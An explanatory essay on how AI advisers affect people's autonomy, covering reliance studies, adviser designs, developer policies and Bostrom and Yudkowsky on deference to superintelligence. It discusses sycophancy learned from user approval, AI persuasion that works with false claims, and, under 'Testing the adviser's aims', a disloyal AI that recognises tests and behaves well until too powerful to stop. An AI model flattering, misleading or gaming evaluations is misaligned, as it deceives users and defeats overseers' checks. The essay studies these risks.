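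Some people in the Claude conversations seem unable to manage without it. They asked whether to shower or eat first, or said they could not think for themselves. But about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude involved people with no working support from family, friends or professionals. These people may have come to Claude because they were already struggling to decide things, though a single conversation can't show whether the struggle or the reliance came first. Some may be coping better with Claude's help than they would without it.

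Trials can establish the order of events, but they are too small to detect rare harm. Suppose that one conversation in 2,000 leaves someone with a seriously distorted belief, which is close to the rate in the Claude data. The researchers could then expect one such case among the roughly 2,000 people in the UK trial who discussed a personal problem. It would not have visibly changed the average, and the researchers' filter might have prevented it.

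A more informative trial would recruit people who face a real decision and assign them at random to an AI adviser, a human one or none. A year or more later, the researchers would ask how the participants' lives had gone and what their friends had noticed. They would also give everyone an unfamiliar problem to work through alone. To cover habits like Ana's, some participants would have to use the adviser every day for months.

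Such a trial would use newer chatbots than the present evidence covers. GPT-4o was already more than a year old when the UK trial began, and most of the Claude conversations involved Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Newer models may flatter people less, but the judges' slight preference for GPT-4o over GPT-5 suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily give better advice.

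For Ana, the biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of long-term data. Participants' willingness to take the chatbot's advice was still rising when the DeepMind trial ended on the fifth day. It can't keep rising at that rate for years, but nobody has yet measured where it levels off.

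## How should an AI adviser be designed so that people still make their own choices?

Ana, who has been a nurse for a year, follows her AI adviser in everything. She asks it whether to go back to accounting, and it concludes that she should. If it tells her so, she will hand in her notice without much thought. If it withholds its conclusion and asks what she thinks, she may work out her own answer. But then it has decided for her that she is better off not hearing something she asked for, which is epistemic paternalism.

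This *disclosure dilemma* is harder for a chatbot's makers than for a friend. If a friend thinks Ana should quit, Ana can usually tell and take that into account. A chatbot can hide its conclusion completely, and whatever its makers decide applies to millions of people, some of whom rely on it far too much while others hardly listen to it.

Some philosophers would keep the verdict but derive it from the user's own values. Others would have the adviser ask questions instead.

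### A verdict from Ana's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu designed their *artificial moral advisor* for people who fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants her cup recycled may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a bin end up, so she throws it in the wrong one. The advisor would help her as follows:

1. She states her principles. If she can't, the software asks what she thinks is right in various situations and works out rules from her answers.
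2. It gathers the facts that matter under those principles.
3. It ranks her options by how well they meet them, and can show her the whole ranking.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on apps that find a cheap restaurant nearby. When it tells someone that she ought to do something, this means only that she ought to do it if she holds the principles behind the advice. Ana's question isn't mainly moral, but the same software could answer it.

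Suppose Ana cares about being useful, having time to rest, and earning money, and the adviser scores both careers out of 10 on each. The scores are invented for this example.

| | Usefulness | Rest | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Accountant | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose Ana is choosing between nursing and accounting, and cares about usefulness, rest and money. If she weights them at 50%, 30% and 20%, nursing wins by 6.3 to 5.7. At 40%, 30% and 30%, accounting wins by 6.1 to 5.7. With rest fixed at 30%, the result changes when usefulness drops below 44%. Few people know their own priorities that precisely. An adviser that just recommended nursing would hide the one judgement that only Ana can make, which is how much each of the three matters to her. It would do better to tell her that the answer depends on whether being useful matters to her a good deal more than money.

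In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) object that people already think their own values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust a machine that applies their own. Users may also feel that their moral work is over once they have set up the machine. If it then stopped working, they would be no better at judging for themselves than before.

That criticism seems a little harsh, since Giubilini and Savulescu also want the advisor to suggest principles that users hadn't considered. Giubilini and colleagues raise a bigger problem for Ana, which is that such designs treat people's values as fixed. If she entered her priorities when she was an accountant, the advisor would judge her life as a nurse by values she held before she had ever worked on a ward. They propose a language model called iSAGE, trained on a person's own past views and decisions,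 that would show her how her values have shifted.

The verdict isn't entirely the user's own, either. Landes and colleagues note that in Giubilini and Savulescu's version, moral experts would build in some basic constraints to prevent immoral advice. Hardly anyone would object to a constraint against cruelty, but experts could disagree about whether to include a duty to stay in a job where people need you.

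### Asking instead of answering

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a *Socratic assistant* in 2020. It gives no verdict and helps users reason instead. Applied to Ana's question, it would do five things:

- Give her facts, such as how many people who return to an old career stay in it.
- Ask what she means by a vague word like "useful".
- Point out contradictions, for example if she said last month that pay didn't matter and now gives it as her main reason.
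- Warn her of biases, such as wanting to quit after every run of night shifts.
- Describe how other people in her position carried out their decision.

Lara, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, later expanded the design into a conversational bot called SocrAI.

The assistant is less neutral than it looks. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?", with which the assistant tells users that they have contradicted themselves. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that the assistant would also check whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible, which requires some view of what is ethical.

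People can also make worse decisions when an adviser withholds its verdict. Suppose that of 100 people with Ana's question, 60 would choose well alone, 70 after an hour of good questions, and 80 if they did what the adviser thought best. An adviser that only asked questions would leave ten people with a worse career than they could have had. That might be worth it if the practice improved their later decisions, but they should have a say in that. Ana may also be asking at the end of a night shift and not want to answer questions for an hour.

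Landes and colleagues defend the Socratic assistant with a distinction between authority and inspiration. An *authority machine* gives advice for people to follow, while an *inspiration machine* gives them something to think about. In their example, Sonja relies on Rahij's word if he tells her that it is raining, but sees the rain for herself if he points out of the window. An inspiration machine does not have to be right to be useful. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper, and this makes her realise that she has. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up could be useful in the same way, as long as people check what it tells them.

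An inspiration machine can make assertions as well as ask questions. It might tell Ana that people who go back to an old job often do so because they miss being good at something, and leave her to consider whether that is true of her. The weak point of this design is that it depends mostly on how she takes such remarks. The machine has to be credible enough that she thinks about them, but not so credible that she just accepts them. Ana has resolved to follow her adviser in everything, so she would probably hear the remark as an instruction to go back.

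Landes and colleagues rely on philosophical argument and did not build or test such a machine. The most relevant evidence they mention is a 2021 study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. The players studied the programs' moves, which are verdicts rather than questions, so seeing a verdict doesn't have to stop people thinking. But a Go player finds out who won at the end of every game, whereas Ana may never learn whether she chose the right career.

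The window example also shows the limits of inspiration. Sonja can see the rain, but Ana can't see the next ten years of her life, so she has to rely on someone's word for a forecast of her satisfaction. An adviser that hinted at the number instead of giving it would only annoy her. But once she has thought about it, she can judge for herself whether a point of satisfaction is worth giving up her patients. A sensible adviser would therefore state its forecasts plainly, along with how often they have been wrong, and be more sparing with its conclusions about what she should do.

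### Who chooses the questions?

Koralus wants AI to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students know the main views on a subject and have considered the main questions, but doesn't try to convert them. Students may not know what the tutor thinks.

Yet the tutor's view does affect the lesson. Koralus says that it guides which questions the tutor raises, and that the tutor will at least raise those his own view answers best. An adviser whose verdict was that Ana should return to accounting could ask about her sleep, her pension and her knees. These are fair questions, and she can answer that none of them matters. But if she doesn't know the verdict that guided the choice of questions, she will find that choice much harder to discount than a stated opinion, so hiding the verdict may influence her more than stating it.

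Koralus's partial answer is that users, rather than a company, should pick the communities whose questions their AI will use. Communities of people who care about getting a subject right tend to agree on which questions anyone should consider, even when they disagree about the conclusions. He calls such a set of questions an *inquiry complex*. Ana could combine a list from experienced nurses with one from people who had left nursing, and if the lists were public, anyone could check them for bias.

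He adds that users should control their own systems, so that no company or government can change them without permission. He also wants users' deliberations to be private enough to protect freedom of thought, and a market in which people can switch between advisers. The popular chatbots of 2026, which run on their makers' computers, don't meet these conditions.

This design is in some tension with Koralus's own case against personalised nudges. He argues that if everyone sees different warnings, people have no shared experience from which to criticise them. His adviser would also be highly personalised, so Ana and a colleague might never face the same questions. Public lists would help, but only if people could also see which questions the adviser left out in a particular conversation.

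Koralus cites a 2024 experiment as an early sign that AI can change people's views without taking away their autonomy. In it, conversations with a chatbot lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the chatbot argued for a conclusion the researchers had chosen, on questions that facts could settle. Although the experiment shows that AI can persuade people with evidence, it didn't test an AI tutor that leaves the conclusion open.

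### What the developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including ones it disagrees with. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should usually put her autonomy ahead of her welfare. It should give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear, but also encourage them to think for themselves.

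Anthropic accepts some dependence on Claude, as long as the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming. Claude may give emotional support, but should care whether the person has other support too. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is a useful test for Koralus's tutor, who passes if he would tell a student his view when asked.

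The phrase about reflection leaves a conflict unresolved. Ana says she is happy to rely on Claude for every decision, but Claude might predict that she would regret this if she thought harder about it. Claude would then have to choose between respecting her present decision and acting on its guess about what she would want on reflection, which raises the problems of ideal adviser theory. The constitution mostly leaves this choice to Claude's judgement.

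OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. The April 2025 version of its *Model Spec* called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's models follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. It argues that if models instead decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

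Some later additions restrict what users can ask for. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise a section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. One of its examples concerns relationship advice. The section is at "root" level, so no user or developer can override it. If Ana told ChatGPT to stop suggesting that she talk to her brother, her instruction could conflict with a rule she cannot change. OpenAI has decided in advance that some reliance is bad for people, whatever they say about it. That may well be right for someone who is lonely and in distress, but it fits poorly with the reason the company gives for its chain of command.

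Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether Ana's reliance is good for her, which can suit the person better but is harder to predict. OpenAI sets more of the limits in advance, so outsiders can see what they are, but a fixed rule will sometimes apply to people who don't need it.

OpenAI has clearer rules for acting on someone's behalf. Since September 2025, its agents have had to stay within the scope agreed with the user, disclose irreversible side effects and prefer reversible actions. An agent that followed these rules could ask Ana whether she was sure about her resignation letter, but it couldn't delete the letter without telling her.

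### Why users' approval is a poor teacher

An AI adviser's written rules compete with whatever else its developers reward in training. Users tend to approve of conversations that put their judgement at risk, and they usually rate the advice before they know how it turned out.

Suppose 100 people ask about a plan, and the plan is good for 60 of them and bad for 40. One adviser always agrees, and another gives its honest view. People who hear that their plan is good give a thumbs up 80% of the time. Those who hear that it is bad do so 50% of the time. A year later, the 40 people with bad plans would give a thumbs up 20% of the time if the adviser had encouraged them and 70% if it had warned them. The other 60 haven't changed their minds. The averages are:

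| | Approval at once | Approval a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 80% | 56% |
| Gives its honest view | 68% | 76% |

Training on immediate approval favours the flatterer. If developers put a weight of *w* on later ratings and 1 − *w* on immediate ones, the flatterer scores 0.80 − 0.24*w* and the honest adviser 0.68 + 0.08*w*. The honest adviser scores higher only if *w* is above 0.12/0.32, or 37.5%. These figures are also invented, but a developer that collects only immediate ratings gives later ratings no weight.

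In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this had weakened the signal that was limiting flattery.

Waiting a year for ratings would be expensive and would solve only part of the problem. If the adviser correctly tells Ana to go back to accounting and she obeys without thinking, she will be as satisfied a year later as if she had worked it out for herself. To reward the adviser for helping her decide, developers would have to measure something else, such as whether she can explain her decision or would still defend it after hearing the best arguments against it.

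Developers have mostly tried more direct remedies. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained the default version of GPT-5 with the help of mental health experts. According to Search Engine Journal, the company found that the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests and reviews by clinicians. OpenAI also tests whether ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce unhealthy dependence. This is progress if it holds outside the tests, but the tests measure what the chatbot writes, not whether people rely on it less.

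*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Model Spec. The Model Spec covers everything from risky situations to style, so a model could do well overall and still be too quick to take Ana's side against her brother.

OpenAI keeps adjusting how ChatGPT sounds. It reports that in February 2026 it made one model better at putting the most important information first when people ask for advice. In early March it reduced "unnecessary" caveats in response to users' feedback, and two weeks later it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Having fewer teasers should help people stop when they have what they came for. The other two changes probably make the advice easier to use, but they also bring the chatbot closer to an authority machine. A caveat that annoys most users might have made Ana think twice.

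### Letting the user choose

An adviser could ask people how directive they want it to be. Ana might choose a verdict on electricity tariffs, a ranked list of holidays and only questions about her career. If she has asked for only questions, she has consented to the adviser withholding its verdict, so Dworkin wouldn't call that paternalistic. ChatGPT already lets users choose its tone and how warm it is. But a warm adviser can be as directive as a cold one, so a setting for directiveness would have to control what the adviser tells people as well as how it phrases it.

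A setting like this would help, but many people never change a default, so the makers would still be choosing for them. People who rely on the adviser too much are also likely to pick the most directive setting, and Ana might even ask the adviser which one to pick. Even on "questions only", an unstated verdict could still shape the adviser's questions.

A better design would let Ana choose each time whether to see the adviser's conclusion, without hiding anything from her. Before she gives her own view, the adviser records its conclusion and reasons where it can't change them. It tells her that it has reached a conclusion, which she can see whenever she likes, and meanwhile offers her the forecasts and some questions. When she opens the conclusion, she can compare it with her own view and check whether the questions were leading her towards it. The adviser also can't adjust its conclusion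 to please her after hearing her view, though it could still flatter her if it already knew from earlier conversations what she wanted to hear.

This removes most of the paternalism, because Ana can get anything the adviser holds back by asking for it. It does less to reduce deference, since she could open every conclusion immediately and do what it recommends. The adviser could point out that she has done this 40 times in a row, or she could tell it on a calm day to make her wait 24 hours before showing its conclusion on anything important. If she wants neither, the makers could slow her down only by overriding a choice they had just given her.

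## Would a machine far wiser than any human change the answer?

Ana has reason to compare her view with the adviser's as long as hers might be better. Suppose the adviser becomes a *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. If it still advises her to go back to accounting and she disagrees, she is almost certainly wrong, and it may seem pointless for her to form a view at all.

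### Bostrom's case for deference

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took roughly this position in *Superintelligence* (2014). His *principle of epistemic deference* is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. The entry *Principle of epistemic deference* on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, calls it a heuristic, or a rule of thumb that can have exceptions.

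Bostrom was thinking of the people who build such a machine and have to give it a goal. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The builders' moral views probably contain serious mistakes, as those of earlier generations did.
2. If they write these views into a superintelligence, the mistakes could become permanent.
3. The superintelligence would be better than its builders at working out what people should value, as it would be at most things.
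4. So the builders should tell it how to look for the answer, and leave as much of the thinking to it as they can.

This looks like the pre-emption view applied to a whole civilisation, but the reasoning doesn't extend to Ana's career. The builders need help because they may get only one chance, whereas Ana can correct most of her mistakes, though she would lose some years doing so.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

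Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, had already proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the builders tell the machine to look for people's *volition*. He imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Like Lonnie with his milk, Fred would choose differently if he knew the facts, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B.

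*Coherent extrapolated volition* proposes a machine that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The machine would then act on the wishes that agree. It would weigh how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%.

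Some of these wishes would be further from people's current views than others. Fred would agree about box B as soon as someone opened it. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and he might never understand some of them. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine should need much more agreement to steer people towards something they can't understand than to keep them away from it. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons beyond us, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This distinction doesn't help Ana much, because with only two options, advising her not to stay in nursing is the same as advising her to go back to accounting.

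A machine far wiser than any human could in principle decide where everyone works. Yudkowsky opposed that even in 2004. He thought humanity's volition should choose a few background rules that people could learn and understand, and "not optimize every detail of individual lives". He meant rules that are something like laws of nature. One current example is that people grow old and die, which he would like to change.

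Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later essay, *Free to Optimize*, where he argues that people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Reliable help may remove the pressure to use one's own strength, so he considers a machine that hides how reliable its help is. A superintelligence might get away with the lie, but people who wanted to steer their lives still wouldn't be doing so. He also points out that meddling by gods smarter than humans makes the world less predictable for people. Ana would find it hard to plan her savings if a machine might rescue her, or might decide that a year of poverty would do her good.

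He doesn't want the machine to obey every wish, however. Between friends, he says, the matter is settled if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of meddling. But he thinks it would be close to murder to give Fred a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. A soft paternalist could agree if Fred hadn't understood the danger. Changing careers is far less dangerous, so even on Yudkowsky's view there is a strong case for leaving the decision to Ana.

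### Advice without an answer key

Yudkowsky also gives a rule for when to rely on a machine: don't trust anything "until you see that it works better than you do". In mathematics, people can often see this. AI systems now solve some research problems, and a mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line, or have a much simpler program check it, without having to trust the system that produced it.

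Ana can't check her advice this way, because she will live only one of the two lives. If the same ability produces both kinds of answer, an adviser that is right whenever anyone can check is probably also right when nobody can. But training may develop the two abilities separately. Developers can reward a system for correct proofs because they can recognise them. For advice on how to live, they have to rely much more on what users or graders approve of, so a system could become brilliant at mathematics while learning only to give career advice that people like.

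Ana can narrow the gap by splitting the advice into parts. Suppose the adviser says that as an accountant she would sleep an hour more each night, that her satisfaction would rise from 5 to 6, and that rest should now matter more to her than being useful. She could check the claim about sleep within a month of going back to accounting. Researchers could check the adviser's satisfaction forecasts across many people. But nobody has a test for how much rest should matter to her, and making the machine more intelligent wouldn't create one.

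She can't rely on her sense that some advice is outrageous, either. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the future the machine would create and approve or reject it beforehand. A judge who rejected it might be preventing a catastrophe or making the same mistake as the people of 1800.

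### What being convinced is worth

Ana could ask the adviser for its reasons and see whether they convince her. But AI systems are already very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare.

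Debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them, and had seen what it would have written in their place, were still 4.1 points behind it. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and AI by 21.3p.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

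How much Ana should learn from being convinced depends on how easily the adviser could have convinced her of something false:

odds that the advice is right, once she is convinced = odds beforehand × (chance of convincing her if it is right / chance of convincing her if it is wrong)

Suppose Ana starts with even odds that the advice is right. A friend who argues badly would convince her 60% of the time when he is right and 20% when he is wrong, so if he convinces her, the odds rise to 3 to 1. A superb persuader might convince her 95% of the time when right and 90% when wrong. The odds would then rise to only 1.06 to 1, and she would learn almost nothing from being convinced. She could still learn a lot from the fact that the adviser *gave* this advice, if she knew that it never argued for anything it believed was false.

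The experiments don't measure these chances for personal advice. The AI systems argued for assigned positions, and Ana knows more about her own job than most people know about a policy. But knowledge protected people only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later. That is less comforting for someone who talks to her adviser every day and could quit her job the same evening. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies removed much of its advantage, so she might do better with an adviser that gave her its two best reasons and then waited.

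### Testing the adviser's aims

Bostrom's principle is about what a superintelligence believes, but Ana hears only what it tells her. She also needs to know that it is honest and on her side, and this gets harder to test as the machine gets cleverer.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana's AI adviser is loyal to her, and that a loyal adviser passes every test of its behaviour. If a disloyal adviser has only a 20% chance of passing them all, a clean record raises the chance that Ana's is loyal to 83%. But if a disloyal adviser can usually tell when people are testing it, and has a 95% chance of passing them all, the same record raises the chance to just 51%.

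Bostrom warned that a machine with bad aims would have reason to behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop. Danaher compares this reasoning with *sceptical theism*, the view that we can't infer from apparently pointless suffering that God has no good reason for it, because God's reasons may be beyond us. Likewise, we couldn't infer from a superintelligence's good behaviour that its aims were good. Critics of sceptical theism reply that it undermines ordinary moral judgement, since any disaster might serve some hidden purpose. Danaher thinks Bostrom's warning could have similarly drastic effects on what we can believe, which might be a reason either to reject the warning or to worry more.

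If testers catch a 2026 model misleading them, that is evidence that current training can produce deceptive systems, and it should lower Ana's trust in later advisers trained in similar ways. A year without such reports should raise her trust much less than a report would lower it, because the newer systems might be harder to catch. Evidence that doesn't depend on the adviser's behavior, such as a reliable reading of its aims from its inner workings, would be more useful.

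### Would it have to police us?

A loyal and honest machine might still interfere in how people live. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold point out that humans often treat each other, and other animals, terribly. A superintelligence with our moral habits would do the same on a larger scale, so for safety we would want it to be morally better than we are. Such a machine might discourage lapses we take for granted, such as favouring our own group over strangers. They worry that it would do this so well that we wouldn't notice its restrictions, and ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo".

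They accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when countries banned slavery and child labour. They also give the more immediate example of an AI system that allocates health care. It might be fairer and more efficient than people are, but it would take away some of senior doctors' current discretion.

A safe machine needs good values, but good values don't give anyone the authority to police others. Price and Vold therefore seem too quick to conclude that if we give machines general intelligence, we will have to give them moral authority too. Suppose Ana asks the adviser to forge a certificate for a nursing course she never finished. It could refuse, try to talk her out of it, or report her to the hospital. Refusing is enough to keep the machine from doing wrong. Reporting her would protect patients, and even Mill would allow someone to stop her for their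 sake, but whether the machine should have that job is a separate question about its practical authority.

People also value governing themselves, so a machine that took human values seriously would count policing people as a harm, though it might sometimes decide that the harm was justified. It would also have to decide what counts as a lapse, and a machine that discouraged favouritism might object to Ana's loyalty to her brother.

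Perfect enforcement would also stop people from helping to expose bad laws by breaking them. From 1850, United States law required people to help return escaped slaves, and those who broke it helped to show how wrong it was. A machine with better values than ours wouldn't enforce such a law, but we would have no independent way to confirm that its values were better. Leaving people able to disobey gives some protection in case its values aren't better.

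### If everyone asks the same adviser

So far we have considered only the risks to Ana. Now suppose that a million people ask whether to change careers, and that each has a 10% chance of getting bad advice. If they ask different advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, about 100,000 of them will get bad advice, give or take a few hundred. If they all ask one adviser, which has a 10% chance of a flaw that misleads everybody, the expected number is still 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

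Ana's own risk is the same in both cases. But in the first case people who get bad advice can see others doing better and copy them, while in the second there is nobody to copy. Real flaws would probably be less extreme and might, for example, mislead only people who change career in middle age. Even good advice can become bad if enough people follow it. If an adviser sends 50,000 accountants into nursing because hospitals are short of staff, the shortage may be over before they qualify.

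Mill saw another danger in uniformity. He argued in *On Liberty* that as long as people are imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living", because we can learn what a way of life is worth only when someone tries it. Few people have the originality to try something new, and many of their attempts fail, but everyone else can adopt what works.

An adviser loyal to each user separately would recommend too few of these experiments. Suppose that people like Ana rate their lives at 6, and someone thinks of a new way to combine work and family. It has an 80% chance of giving them a 4 and a 20% chance of giving them a 9, for an average of 5. A loyal adviser would advise each of them against it, so nobody would find out which it was. Suppose instead that one person tried it for a year, and that 1,000 similar people would switch if it turned out to be a 9. She would lose 1 point on average,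 but the others' expected gain would be 0.2 × 1,000 × 3 = 600 points a year.

The adviser could ask for volunteers to try a new way of life, tell them the odds and perhaps arrange for them to be paid. If it chose people secretly, they would be subjects in an experiment they never agreed to. Mill's argument would lose much of its force if a superintelligence could predict how a new way of life would turn out without anyone trying it. But it would have fewer human reports to learn from about new ways of life than about familiar ones.

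There is some evidence that AI advice could make people more alike. Powdthavee found in 2026 that language models understate how much people differ in life satisfaction, and an adviser with this fault would tend to give different people similar advice. In the persuasion experiments, 48% of people who started out opposed to a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to different groups of humans. If a popular adviser took the same side with everyone, many of its users' opinions might converge. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But most of the effect of a single conversation wore off, and neither study tested whether people who use AI come to live more alike.

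An adviser could also make people's lives more varied. Mill complained that most people follow custom, and a machine with information on thousands of ways to live could tell Ana about some that nobody in her town has tried.

### If people knew that the adviser was right

Suppose someone solves all these problems, and everyone knows that the adviser is right, honest and loyal. Ana would then have no reason to weigh its forecasts against her own. Instead of worrying about whether she would sleep better as an accountant, she could ask the adviser.

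The adviser might still leave some decisions to the person it advises, either because the options were on a par or because choosing for herself was good for her. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for something similar for humanity as a whole. The machine would replace itself with something else or shut down if people, knowing more, would not want it to act on their extrapolated wishes.

Some acts count only if a particular person performs them. The adviser may have known beforehand that Ana's brother should release her from her promise and that he would, but she was still bound until he did. Similarly, a machine could know that Ana ought to forgive her manager, but it couldn't forgive him for her.

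Laws are similar if, as Estlund argues, being right doesn't by itself make someone the boss. Voters might know that the adviser was right about how limiting night shifts would affect hospitals, and still be the only people entitled to decide whether to limit them. Yudkowsky hoped that people would eventually vote directly on how to run their world, once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.
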